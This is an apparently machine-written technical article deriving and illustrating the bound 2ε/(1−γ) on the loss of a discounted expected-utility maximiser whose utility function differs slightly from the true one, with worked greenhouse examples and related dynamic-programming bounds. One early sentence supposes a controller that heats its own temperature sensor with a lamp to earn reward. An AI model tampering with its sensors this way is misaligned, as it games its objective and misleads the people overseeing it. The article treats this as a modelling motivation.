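# How errors in a utility function affect the optimality of a discounted expected-utility maximiser

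## The agent, its discounting and the size of an error

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that calculates the probability-weighted average of those numbers for each available course of action, then chooses the course with the highest average. Economists and decision theorists use this to model rational choice, and AI researchers use it to model goal-directed systems. When the agent makes a series of choices over time, the model usually includes a discount, so that later utility counts for less than the same utility now.

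Whether a designer writes the utility function or a learning procedure estimates it from examples, it may differ slightly from what the designer wanted. An agent that plans perfectly will then pursue the slightly wrong goal. Its exact worst-case loss depends only on the size of the error and the strength of the discount.

### Actions, percepts and histories

Once a minute, a greenhouse controller opens or closes a vent, and a sensor then returns a temperature. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the general version of this loop. At each step the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept from another finite set. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy gives the next action for every possible history. A belief gives the probability of each possible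 next percept for every history and action. It must give every percept a positive probability, so that the agent can still forecast what comes next after a very surprising reading.

In this model, the odds of what happens next can depend on the whole history, not just on the current state as many textbook models assume. The plants may wilt today because of a frost three weeks ago, and the agent's belief can reflect that. The model is still used in the theory of very general agents. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, uses the same kind of history and the same form of discounting, with rewards between 0 and 1.

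After each percept, the utility function assigns that step a utility between 0 and 1, based on the whole history so far. Reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries to maximise its total reward, is a special case where each percept contains a reward and the step's utility equals that reward. Everitt and colleagues prefer the wider definition because it lets the goal refer to the agent's own actions. For example, a greenhouse controller rewarded for a warm reading might learn to heat the sensor with a lamp, and a utility function that takes actions into account can assign lower utility to doing so.

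### Discounting

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Utility one step later counts γ times as much, utility two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. A stream of utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and onwards therefore adds up to

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + γ³u₄ + …

No step yields more than 1, so an agent's total cannot exceed the sum of the weights, S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …. Multiplying S by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, and subtracting this from S leaves only the leading 1. Therefore (1 − γ)S = 1, or S = 1/(1 − γ). The total is at most 10 when γ = 0.9 and at most 100 when γ = 0.99.

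This number is usually called the effective horizon. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of the field's statistical problems, explains the name. Suppose that after every step the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops for good. It then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and an agent that maximises its undiscounted total up to the stop behaves just like one that maximises the discounted sum. Steps beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, and later steps carry the other 37%.

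In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) give several reasons for discounting: technical limits on what an algorithm can handle, growing uncertainty about the future, and the difficulty of comparing futures whose total utilities are infinite. They also argue for using the same discount factor at every step, because among schemes that do not depend on the date, it is the only one that keeps preferences consistent over time, so that a plan that looks best today still looks best when it is time to carry it out.

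Summing discounted utilities over time steps restricts what an agent can care about. Everitt and colleagues point out that two futures which agree for the first n steps can differ in total utility by at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.004, while total utility can be as high as 100. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) formulates a more general class of utility functions for agents of this type, but the bound on utility errors is for the discounted sum.

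### Value and loss

The value of a policy at a given history is the discounted sum that the agent can expect from that point onwards if it follows the policy:

V_u(π, h) = E[ u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + … ]

In this formula π is the policy, h is the history so far, h₁ is the history one step later, h₂ the history two steps later, and E is the average over percepts according to the belief. The same quantity can be built up one step at a time: the value of an action is the expected utility of the next step plus γ times the value of the history that results. (Everitt and colleagues print this recursion correctly. The version in Tětek and colleagues lacks the γ, a slip that does no harm, because their bound rests on the sum.)

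The true utility u* measures the agent's performance, while the agent maximises its own utility u. Values under both utilities are calculated with the same discount factor and the same correct belief, so any loss comes from the difference between u and u*. The agent plans perfectly, which means that its policy attains the highest possible V_u at every history. Such a policy always exists in this model. If two actions tie for best under u, the agent may take either, so any guarantee must also hold when it takes the one that is worse under u*.

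The agent's loss at a history is the amount by which it falls short under the true utility:

loss(h) = (highest V_u*(π′, h) over all policies π′) − V_u*(π, h)

A δ-optimiser is an agent whose loss is at most δ at every history. An agent with δ = 0 is perfect by the standard of u*.

The words "at every history" mean that a δ-optimiser must do well from late histories too. Value is calculated from the agent's current position, so the next step has weight 1 whether it is the agent's first or its ten-thousandth. Suppose an agent could earn 1 at every step, but does so for only 1,000 steps and then earns nothing ever again. Discounted back to the start, the failure reduces value by about 0.004, so the agent looks very nearly perfect from the first step. At step 1,000 its loss is 100, the largest possible. Tětek and colleagues measure loss in the second way, without discounting it back, because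 they want to know how the agent performs for the people who are around at that later time.

### What an error of 0.01 means

The remaining quantity is the size of the error. The uniform error ε (epsilon) is the largest difference between the two utility functions over all histories:

ε = sup over h of |u(h) − u*(h)|

"Sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that no difference exceeds. The agent's utility may be too high after some histories and too low after others, so ε caps the difference in both directions. This is a strict measure because it ignores how likely each history is. If u is off by 0.3 after one history and exact after all others, ε is 0.3.

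The statement "the utility function is off by 0.01" means nothing by itself, because utilities have no natural unit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function. The preferences determine that function only up to a choice of unit and zero point. Multiplying every utility by 7 turns an error of 0.01 into 0.07, but the agent ranks all gambles as before. Adding 3 to every utility also leaves the ranking unchanged. The same holds for discounted utilities received at each step, since adding a constant c at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy.

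So we have to fix the range of the utility function before we can interpret the size of an error. Suppose that the true utility of a minute in the greenhouse runs from −20 for a hard frost to 30 for ideal growing weather. Adding 20 and dividing by 50 rescales this range to run from 0 to 1. The agent's utility needs the same conversion, which turns a discrepancy of half a unit on the old scale into ε = 0.01. ε is then a fraction of the gap in true utility between the worst step and the best.

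Tětek and colleagues consider both relative and absolute errors for beliefs, but only absolute errors for utility. They explain that relative utility usually means a comparison with a default action of doing nothing, and the model has no such action. Without a meaningful zero, adding a constant to the utility scale would change an error measured as a percentage of the true utility.

This kind of conversion fits any utility with fixed upper and lower limits into the interval from 0 to 1. Tětek and colleagues add that it also works for some growing utilities. If the ceiling on a step's utility rises by 0.5 per cent each step, one can divide out that growth and multiply the discount factor by 1.005 instead, which raises it from 0.99 to 0.99495. The effective horizon then roughly doubles, to 198 steps. With growth of 2 per cent a step, the combined factor exceeds 1, totals can become infinite,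 and the method fails.

Even on a fixed scale, two utility functions can differ and still rank every policy in the same order, so a positive ε need not make the agent less than optimal under u*. But ε can be used to guarantee a limit on how far from optimal the agent is. Suppose an agent plans perfectly for u, and u has uniform error ε with respect to u*. What is the smallest δ for which the agent is certain to be a δ-optimiser under u*?

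### The origin of the question and the bound

Everitt and colleagues built their model to find out whether a rational agent that can rewrite itself would change its own goals. They scored each agent by its initial utility function, tacitly assuming that this function captured what its designers wanted, and left open how to define a good utility function. Tětek and colleagues kept the model but dropped that assumption, distinguishing the agent's utility function from the correct one, u*. Their paper also covers agents that choose imperfectly, hold inaccurate beliefs or discount too steeply. It appeared in 2020 and was part of SafeAI, an AI safety workshop held online in February 2021. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) lists it in a session on safe autonomous agents.

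Tětek and colleagues prove that the agent loses at most δ = 2ε/(1 − γ). They also prove that some agent in some environment loses exactly this much, so no smaller bound in terms of ε and γ alone could hold.

The running example has γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The most an agent can earn is then 100, and the bound on its loss is 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2, or 2 per cent of the maximum. With γ = 0.9 the maximum is 10 and the bound is 0.2, again 2 per cent. The discount factor cancels, so the bound is always 2ε times the maximum. At ε = 0.5 the bound equals the maximum and no longer rules out any possible loss.

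Researchers in dynamic programming, which solves sequential decision problems by computing the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, had proved bounds of this kind long before. Porteus (1971), in *Some Bounds for Discounted Sequential Decision Processes*, bounded the best attainable return, and a 1987 textbook by Bertsekas contains a bound on the loss from acting on an inaccurate value function. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened the textbook bound slightly and extended it to inaccurate payoffs. They start from an error in the estimated value of a state, which covers the whole future, so the numbers are very different. In the standing example, an error of 0.01 per step can build up to an error of 1 in the value function, and their formula for inaccurate payoffs then guarantees only that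 the loss is at most 200, twice the maximum.

Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in discounted payoff does not necessarily mean near success, and this applies equally to utility errors. The figure of 2 per cent compares the loss with 100, but in many environments the agent can earn far less than 100. Tětek and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a loss with what is attainable in the given environment. If the best policy can earn only 5, a loss of 2 is 40 per cent of that.

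The agent can even lose everything it could have gained. Suppose the true utility is 1 at the step on which the agent reaches a certain goal, which is one step away, and 0 at all other steps. Suppose the agent's utility is 0.99 for reaching the goal, 0.01 for every step of waiting before that, and 0 afterwards, so that no value is off by more than 0.01. By the agent's utility, going to the goal at once is worth 0.99, waiting for ever is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, and waiting before going is worth something in between. The agent therefore waits for ever and gets a true value of 0, when it could have got 1. This loss is half of what the bound allows.

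## From an error at each step to a bound on the total loss

The proof that the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) first bounds the difference between a single policy's value under u and its value under u*, then uses that bound to compare the agent's policy with the best one.

### One policy under two utility functions

Suppose the greenhouse controller follows some fixed policy, good or bad, from a history h onwards. The policy determines its actions and the belief determines the odds of each percept, so every possible future has the same probability whichever utility function scores it. Only the scores differ. One step ahead they differ by at most ε in every possible future, so their averages also differ by at most ε. The same holds two steps ahead, where the difference has weight γ, and three steps ahead, where it has weight γ². Adding up all the steps gives

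|V_u(π, h) − V_u*(π, h)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

This is Lemma 16 of Tětek and colleagues. In the running example, the two values of a policy differ by at most 0.01 × 100 = 1.

Value is the average of an infinite sum, but the argument adds up infinitely many averages without showing that this gives the same result. The two are not always equal. Suppose a gambler bets 1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after every loss and stops at the first win. The expected gain on each bet is 0, so the averages add up to 0. But the gambler finishes 1 ahead with probability 1, so the average of the sum is 1.

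Discounted utilities shrink over time, unlike the gambler's stakes, which grow without limit. Tětek and colleagues use the monotone convergence theorem, which permits exchanging the expectation and the infinite sum whenever no term is negative, as with utilities between 0 and 1. A more elementary argument splits the sum after n steps. The exchange is always valid for the first n steps because they form a finite sum. The remaining steps are together worth at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) in any future, and therefore also on average. With γ = 0.99 and n = 2,000, this bound is below 0.0000002, and it approaches zero as n grows.

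Reinforcement learning researchers usually encounter this inequality as part of the simulation lemma, which bounds how much a policy's value can change when one model of the environment replaces another. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a standard version for models that may differ in both their rewards and their transition probabilities. If only the rewards differ, the bound is again ε/(1 − γ).

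Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, use matrix algebra to derive the inequality for environments with finitely many states. If r lists the reward in each state under a given policy and P lists the transition probabilities, the policy's values are (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of the inverse gives the expected discounted number of visits to every state from one starting state. Each row sums to 1/(1 − γ), so changing every reward by at most ε changes every value by at most ε/(1 − γ).

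### The agent's policy and the best policy

Let π be the agent's policy, π* the best policy under u*, and c the most by which the values of any policy under the two utility functions can differ. Lemma 8 of Tětek and colleagues rests on a chain of three inequalities:

V_u*(π*, h) − c ≤ V_u(π*, h) ≤ V_u(π, h) ≤ V_u*(π, h) + c

The left and right inequalities hold because no policy's value changes by more than c. The middle one holds because the agent plans perfectly for u, so no policy has a higher value under u than the agent's policy. Comparing the ends of the chain shows that the loss is at most 2c. Since c is at most ε/(1 − γ), the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

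For example, suppose the best policy is truly worth 60. Under u it is worth at least 59. The agent chooses a different policy only if that policy is worth at least 59 under u, so its true value is at least 58.

The bound has a factor of 2 because the agent compares two policies and can misjudge both. Its utility function u may undervalue the best policy by 1 and overvalue a worse one by 1, so the two can appear equal when the best is actually better by 2. If u valued one of them correctly, the loss would be at most 1.

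Lemma 8 holds regardless of why the values are wrong, and Tětek and colleagues use it again for agents with inaccurate beliefs. They assume that the limit c holds for all policies, although the chain uses it only for π and π*. The wider assumption is hard to avoid in practice because a designer seldom knows in advance which policy the agent will adopt.

The argument works from any history h, so the agent is a δ-optimiser with δ = 2ε/(1 − γ), which is the upper bound in Theorem 9 of Tětek and colleagues. The bound also holds for agents that can rewrite their own policies, because a perfect planner rewrites itself only in ways that do not reduce expected utility according to its own utility function.

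If the agent plans imperfectly and its policy falls short of the highest attainable V_u by up to η, the middle inequality weakens by η and the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) + η. The planning error is not multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) because η is already a shortfall in total value.

True utilities are never negative, so the loss cannot exceed the value of the best policy, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). For example, the agent that waits forever one step from its goal could not lose more than 1, although the bound is 2. When only ε and γ are known, the full bound on the loss is the smaller of 2ε/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ).

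### The route through value functions

Singh and Yee consider an agent with a table that estimates each state's value under the best policy, with an error of at most c in each entry. The agent acts greedily, choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate payoff and γ times the expected table entry of the next state. If it knows the payoffs exactly, its loss is at most 2γc/(1 − γ).

The proof starts from the state where the greedy policy has its largest loss, L. The table's values may be too high by c for the states that follow the greedy action and too low by c for those that follow the best action. Both errors are discounted by γ, so the greedy action can be worse than the best one by up to 2γc, even if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. If it keeps following the greedy policy instead, it can lose up to L more from the next state on, also discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2γc + γL, so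 L ≤ 2γc/(1 − γ).

If the payoffs are also off by up to ε, each comparison of two actions can go wrong by a further 2ε. Singh and Yee give the resulting bound as their Corollary 1:

loss ≤ (2γc + 2ε)/(1 − γ)

This formula applies to the agent that plans perfectly for u. Its table holds the best attainable values under u, and these differ from the best attainable values under u* by at most ε/(1 − γ), since no policy's value changes by more than that. Substituting c = ε/(1 − γ) gives

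(2γε/(1 − γ) + 2ε)/(1 − γ) = 2ε/(1 − γ)²

In the running example this bound is 200, whereas direct summation gives 2. Singh and Yee show that if every entry in a table of action values is within c of its true value, the loss is at most 2c/(1 − γ), which is also 200 in the example.

The excess comes from counting the same errors many times. An error in the utility of the tenth step affects the table entry that the agent consults at the first step, the entry it consults at the second, and so on up to the tenth. The corollary charges for it each time, so the error at step k counts k times:

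2(ε + 2γε + 3γ²ε + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ)²

Direct summation counts every error once for each of the two policies.

For an arbitrary table, it is right to count the error again at every step. An example with two states reaches the bound 2γc/(1 − γ) exactly, although the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe it as probably loose. In state B every step yields 1. In state A the agent can move to B, which yields 1, or stay, which yields 0.802. With γ = 0.99 both states are truly worth 100. Suppose the table puts A at 100.1 and B at 99.9, so that c = 0.1. Staying then appears to be worth 0.802 + 0.99 × 100.1 = 99.901, and moving appears to be worth 1 + 0.99 × 99.9 = 99.901. The agent may break the tie by staying. It then faces the same tie at every later step, so it can stay for ever and lose 0.198 a step, for a discounted total of 19.8, which equals 2 × 0.99 × 0.1/0.01.

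Value errors of up to 0.1 correspond to a utility error of ε = 0.001, which is too small to produce this behaviour. For staying to look as good as moving, the errors in u would have to make up a difference of 0.198 at every step, and two errors of 0.001 make up only 0.002. The table can cause a larger loss because its entries need not be consistent with each other. It gives A a higher value than B even though no policy could ever obtain the difference. When an agent computes a value function exactly from u, every entry equals the utility of the next step plus the discounted value of what follows, so an overestimated value must come from overestimated utilities further on.

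Direct summation also helps with tables that do not come from a utility function. As Singh and Yee note, nobody can calculate c without knowing the true optimal values. A programmer can instead have the algorithm recompute every entry once from the others and measure the largest change, k. Porteus's inequality gives c ≤ k/(1 − γ), so the bound becomes 2γk/(1 − γ)², which is 198 for k = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

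Treating the changes as payoff errors gives a shorter argument. If we add to the payoffs in each state the amount by which the old entry exceeds the recomputed one, the old table is the optimal value function for the altered payoffs. The amount added is the same for every action in a state, so the greedy policy stays the same and is optimal for the altered payoffs. These differ from the true payoffs by at most k, so the loss is at most 2k/(1 − γ), or 2 instead of 198. Singh and Yee mention that Williams and Baird had derived tighter bounds of this type in 1993.

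### Errors in one direction and errors that change over time

The two-part proof gives a better bound when more is known about the error than its maximum size. Suppose that u − u* always lies between a and b. The value of every policy then changes by at least a/(1 − γ) and at most b/(1 − γ), and the chain of inequalities gives

loss ≤ (b − a)/(1 − γ)

Setting a = −ε and b = ε gives the original bound. If the agent's utility is sometimes too high by up to ε but never too low, then a = 0 and b = ε, and the bound halves, to 1 in the running example.

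Only variation in the error can cause a loss. Suppose a greenhouse controller overrates the utility of every minute by between 0.03 and 0.04. Its uniform error is 0.04, which gives a bound of 8. But a constant excess of 0.03 raises the value of all policies equally, so only the remaining variation of 0.01 can mislead the controller, and the loss is at most 1.

The error may also depend on how far ahead the step is. Let ε₁ be the largest error one step ahead, ε₂ the largest error two steps ahead, and so on. The discount weights then apply to the separate errors:

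loss ≤ 2(ε₁ + γε₂ + γ²ε₃ + …)

If u is off by 0.01 for the next 100 steps and exact afterwards, the bound falls from 2 to about 1.27. An error that starts at 0.0001 and grows by 0.0001 with each step gives a bound of 2, the same as a constant error of 0.01. But the bound on the remaining loss then grows with time, because after 1,000 steps the error has already reached about 0.1.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses a sum of this kind to bound the gap between a plan's value in a simulator and its value in reality. The bound on errors in the predicted response is the same at every step, while the bound on errors caused by mispredicted states grows in proportion to the time elapsed. The paper multiplies both by the discount weights and sums the results up to a final step T.

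### Other ways of weighting time

The same summation works when the weights are not powers of γ. With any weights w₁, w₂, w₃, …, the value of a policy changes by at most ε times their sum, and the loss is at most 2ε(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …). *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes several alternatives, including power discounting, which can give step t the weight 1/t². These weights add up to about 1.64, so with ε = 0.01 the bound at the start is about 0.033.

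An agent with these weights becomes more far-sighted as it ages. At step 1,000, after rescaling so that the current step has weight 1, the remaining weights add up to about 1,000 and the bound is about 20, which is still 2 per cent of the most the agent could earn. With hyperbolic weights such as 1/(1 + t), the sum is infinite, so the method gives no bound.

The weights must also be consistent over time. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate why with an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can stop at the first step for a reward of 1/2, at the second for 2/3, at the third for 3/4, and so on, and earns nothing until it stops. At every step it prefers to wait, because the next reward is larger and still within its horizon, so it never stops and earns nothing.

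This agent's utility function is accurate, so 2ε times the sum of the weights is 0, but the agent loses 2/3 by the weights it used at the first step. The middle inequality in the proof fails because the agent keeps abandoning its plans, so the policy it follows is not the best one by its original weights. Lattimore and Hutter prove that plans stay consistent in every environment exactly when the weights used at any later time are proportional to the original weights on the remaining steps. Powers of γ meet this condition, and so do the weights 1/t² if t counts from the agent's first step and does not restart at each decision.

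A fixed lifetime of T steps without discounting also meets this condition. All T weights are 1, so the loss is at most 2εT. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 2, as in the running example, and it falls to 0.2 when ten steps remain. Tětek and colleagues list the undiscounted finite case among their proposals for future work, but for utility errors the same proof works unchanged.

Some utility functions assign a single number to a complete history instead of adding up steps, as when a game ends in a win or a loss. If the agent's number is within ε of the true one for every complete history, each policy's value changes by at most ε, and an agent that follows a best policy under its own utility loses at most 2ε. This bound has no factor 1/(1 − γ) because ε is now an error in the total, so the missing factor does not make such agents safer. Dividing all totals in the running example by 100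 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1 and changes the bound from 2 to 0.02, which is also 2ε.

### Proportional errors

An error may also be proportional to the true utility. Suppose that u is never below (1 − δ)u* or above (1 + δ)u*, where δ is now a fraction such as 0.01. The same limits then apply to the value of every policy, because a weighted average of utilities scales in the same way as the utilities themselves. The agent's policy is worth at least as much under u as the best policy is, so

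(1 + δ) V_u*(π, h) ≥ V_u(π, h) ≥ V_u(π*, h) ≥ (1 − δ) V_u*(π*, h)

The agent therefore keeps at least a fraction (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) of the best attainable value. For δ = 0.01 this is just over 98 per cent, whatever the discount factor. If the best policy is worth 5, the agent loses at most 0.1, compared with up to 2 under a uniform error of 0.01.

The guarantee is stronger because it assumes more about the error. Since no true utility exceeds 1, a proportional error of 0.01 is also a uniform error of at most 0.01, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the agent that waits forever assigns 0.01 to a step whose true utility is 0. A proportional error cannot do this for any δ, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

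Tětek and colleagues avoid relative errors for utility because the model has no natural zero point, and the choice of zero strongly affects the proportional bound. Adding 1 to the true utility of every step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but raises the value of a policy worth 5 to 105. The agent may then lose just under 2 per cent of 105, or about 2.08, which is more than 40 per cent of the original 5. The proportional bound is therefore useful only where zero has a definite meaning, such as a harvest of no tomatoes.

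### A current use in sample-complexity proofs

Theorists use the same inequality to prove results about sample complexity, the number of observations a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy. In a common setting, the learner tries every action in every state n times, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and computes an optimal policy for the estimated model. This policy depends on the same samples that determine the model's accuracy, which complicates the analysis. When two actions are nearly tied, a slight change in the samples can change the policy.

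*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with this by deliberately making the rewards slightly wrong. Before planning, the learner adds a random amount between 0 and a small number ξ to each reward. With high probability, the best action in every state then beats all the others by at least a fixed amount. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.000005, the formula that Zurek and Chen quote from this work guarantees a gap of only about 5 × 10⁻¹³, with 95 per cent probability. The proof only requires the gap to be positive, because any positive gap keeps the policy fixed under small enough changes to the model.

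By the bound on utility errors, the loss from altering the rewards is at most 2ξ/(1 − γ). Zurek and Chen choose ξ = (1 − γ)/(2n), which limits this loss to 1/n. With γ = 0.99 and n = 1,000, the learner adds at most 0.000005 to any reward and loses at most 0.001 in the estimated model. The sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so the extra loss hardly matters. Because the added amounts are never negative, the bound for one-sided errors would halve the limit on this loss.

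Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, study an algorithm that improves a table of action values over several rounds. In each round, one part of the sampling noise has exactly the same effect as a small change in the rewards, though no one has deliberately changed them. They make the same comparison as in Lemma 8 for a policy that is optimal under the changed rewards, but weight the errors by how often they occur under each policy instead of assuming the worst error at every step.

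However, the algorithm returns a policy that is greedy with respect to an approximate table, so the table's remaining error enters the loss with an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), as in the bounds of Singh and Yee. To compensate, Wang and colleagues make the table more accurate by running the final round for a number of iterations proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁵ instead of 1/(1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.99, this makes the final round 10,000 times as long.

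## Examples in which the loss reaches the bound

A valid upper bound can still be too cautious. An argument might show that no agent loses more than 2 when in fact none can lose more than 1.5. Tětek and colleagues rule this out for utility errors with an environment that has a single percept and two actions, 0 and 1. The percept carries no information, as if the greenhouse sensor had stuck at one temperature, so a history is in effect a list of the agent's own actions. The true utility of a step is 1 after action 1 and 1 − 2ε after action 0. The agent's utility is 1 − ε after either action. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the numbers are:

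| | True utility u* | Agent's utility u | True value if repeated for ever | Value under u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 99 |
| Action 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 98 | 99 |

Any mixture of the two actions is also worth 99 under u, so every policy is optimal under u. The policy that always takes action 0 loses 0.02 at each step, or 0.02 × 100 = 2 in total, which equals the bound. The same calculation gives 2ε/(1 − γ) for any discount factor γ. The agent faces the same choice at every step, so its loss is also 2 at every later history.

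This proves the second half of Theorem 9. According to the paper's overview, all its bounds are tight up to a constant factor. Here the factor is 1, so the result is stronger than that description suggests.

Such a utility function can easily arise in practice. Suppose people rate each minute in the greenhouse on a scale of 50 grades, each covering 0.02 of the range, and the agent's utility is the midpoint of the grade. True utilities of 0.98 and 1 both fall in the top grade and become 0.99. The error never exceeds 0.01, but the agent has no reason to prefer the better of two actions whose true utilities fall in the same grade.

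### Ties and near-ties

Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent always takes action 0. If it always took action 1, it would lose nothing, even though its utility function would be just as wrong. The assumption is legitimate because the bound has to hold however the agent breaks ties. Singh and Yee also allow their greedy policies to break ties in any way.

The loss is almost as large when the agent strictly prefers action 0. We can raise the true utility of action 0 by a small amount s, to 1 − 2ε + s, and the agent's utility for it by the same amount, to 1 − ε + s. Both errors are still exactly ε, and every perfect planner for u now takes action 0 at every step. The loss is (2ε − s)/(1 − γ). With s = 0.0001, the agent assigns 0.9901 to action 0 and 0.99 to action 1, and it loses 1.99. With s = 0.000001, it loses 1.9999. So no bound below 2 would be correct, even for agents that never face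 a tie.

Ties also appear in the worst cases for other bounds in dynamic programming. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2012) considers value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes a table of state values, with a small error in each round. In one state of its example, the agent can stay and incur a penalty or move on without one. The accumulated errors make the two options look equally good, and a policy that stays for ever loses exactly what the bound allows. If the errors within a round differ by up to 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the penalty for staying approaches 0.99 a step as the number of rounds grows, which gives a discounted total of 99. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives an example that reaches the same kind of bound in the limit, using a chain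 of states in which only one state has a tie in any given round.

For value iteration, Scherrer shows that an agent can lower the limiting bound from 99 to 0.99 by cycling through the policies from all the rounds instead of repeating the last one. The agent then no longer makes the same bad decision forever. Cycling does not help with an error in the utility function. In the example with two actions, every policy is optimal under u, so a cycle of optimal policies may consist of action 0 alone.

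### Errors above one half

Theorem 9 sets no upper limit on ε, but the example works only up to ε = 0.5. When ε = 0.5, the true utilities are 1 and 0, the agent assigns utility 0.5 to both actions, and it can lose the full 100. For a larger ε, the true utility of action 0 would have to be negative, which the model does not allow.

For errors between 0.5 and 1, the agent can lose the maximum possible discounted utility, 1/(1 − γ), even without a tie between actions. With ε = 0.7, it can assign utility 0.3 to an action whose true utility is 1 and 0.7 to an action whose true utility is 0. It then strictly prefers the second action and, with γ = 0.99, loses 100. At ε = 1, the agent's utility can be 1 minus the true utility, which reverses the true ranking of actions.

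### What every worst case has in common

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare an agent's policy π with the best policy π* by adding and subtracting their values in an inaccurate model. For utility errors, this gives an exact equation for the loss:

loss = [V_u*(π*) − V_u(π*)] + [V_u(π) − V_u*(π)] − [V_u(π) − V_u(π*)]

The loss is the amount by which u underestimates the value of the best policy, plus the amount by which it overestimates the value of the agent's policy, minus the agent's apparent advantage. The apparent advantage is the value of the agent's policy under u minus the value of the best policy under u, and it is never negative for a perfect planner. The loss is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 in the example with the tie and 1 + 1 − 0.01 = 1.99 in the strict version with s = 0.0001.

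The loss reaches the bound exactly only if the underrating and the overrating each equal ε/(1 − γ) and the apparent advantage is zero, so that the two policies tie under u. Every step carries some weight, so an error below ε at any step would reduce the total. Therefore u must underrate the best policy and overrate the agent's policy by the full ε at every step, in every future that has a positive probability. If the agent strictly prefers its own policy, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the bound but cannot reach it.

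This also explains why the agent that waits forever one step from its goal loses only half of what the bound allows. Its utility function overrates waiting by 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 1, but underrates going to the goal by 0.01 at only one step. The loss is the sum of these two errors minus the apparent advantage of waiting, which is 0.01, so it equals 1 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 1.

For the loss to reach the bound, the agent's policy and the best policy cannot share any history after the starting point, because u would have to be both too high and too low there. They must therefore differ at the first action. If they agree for the first 100 steps, the loss from the start is at most 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.73. Independent random errors would almost never have the pattern that the bound requires.

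The loss stays below the bound when an agent's utility depends only on what it perceives, such as a reward signal. In this model every percept has a positive probability after every action, so any sequence of percepts that can occur under one policy can also occur under the other. The errors therefore cannot all have the signs needed to reach the bound. The loss can still come very close. Suppose there are two percepts, with true utilities 1 and 0.98, and the agent assigns 0.99 to both. If each action produces its usual percept with probability 0.999 and the other percept otherwise, the agent can lose 0.01996 a step, or 1.996 in total.

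The loss depends only on the errors and the tie, not on the general level of utility. If we lower every utility in the original example by 0.98, the loss is still 2, but the best policy's total discounted utility is now also 2, so all of it is lost.

Small changes to the example show that the refined bounds are tight too. If we add 0.01 to the agent's utility at every step, that utility is exactly right for action 1 and 0.02 too high for action 0. The agent behaves as before and can still lose 2. The uniform error is now 0.02, so the basic bound rises to 4, but the bound for errors between a and b is (0.02 − 0)/(1 − 0.99) = 2, which equals the loss. If u is instead off by 0.01 for 100 steps and exact afterwards, the corresponding example has a gap of 0.02 between the actions for 100 steps and no gap later. The agent can then lose 1.27, which equals the bound for changing errors.

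For proportional errors of 1 per cent, let action 1 be worth 1 and action 0 be worth 0.99/1.01, or about 0.9802. A utility function that underrates action 1 by 1 per cent and overrates action 0 by 1 per cent assigns 0.99 to both. The agent may then choose action 0 and get only about 98.02 per cent of the best attainable value, which is the guaranteed minimum.

### The two halves of the proof, taken separately

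The proof of the upper bound combines an inequality for the value of one policy with an inequality that compares two policies. The combination may not be tight even if each inequality is.

A bound derived through value functions can be loose for an agent that plans perfectly for u, because an arbitrary table of values can combine errors that never occur together in such an agent. The example with two actions is needed to show that the loss can reach the bound, because both inequalities hold with equality at once in that example.

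Lobel and Parr have an even simpler example for the value of a single policy. It has two states, and the agent can never leave the one it starts in. The true reward is 1 at every step in one state and 0 in the other. A model with the correct transitions that puts the higher reward at 0.99 gives that state a value of 99 instead of 100, and the difference of 1 is exactly ε/(1 − γ). The zero-reward state doesn't affect this calculation. Lobel and Parr include it for models that also get the transitions wrong, in which the process can move between states.

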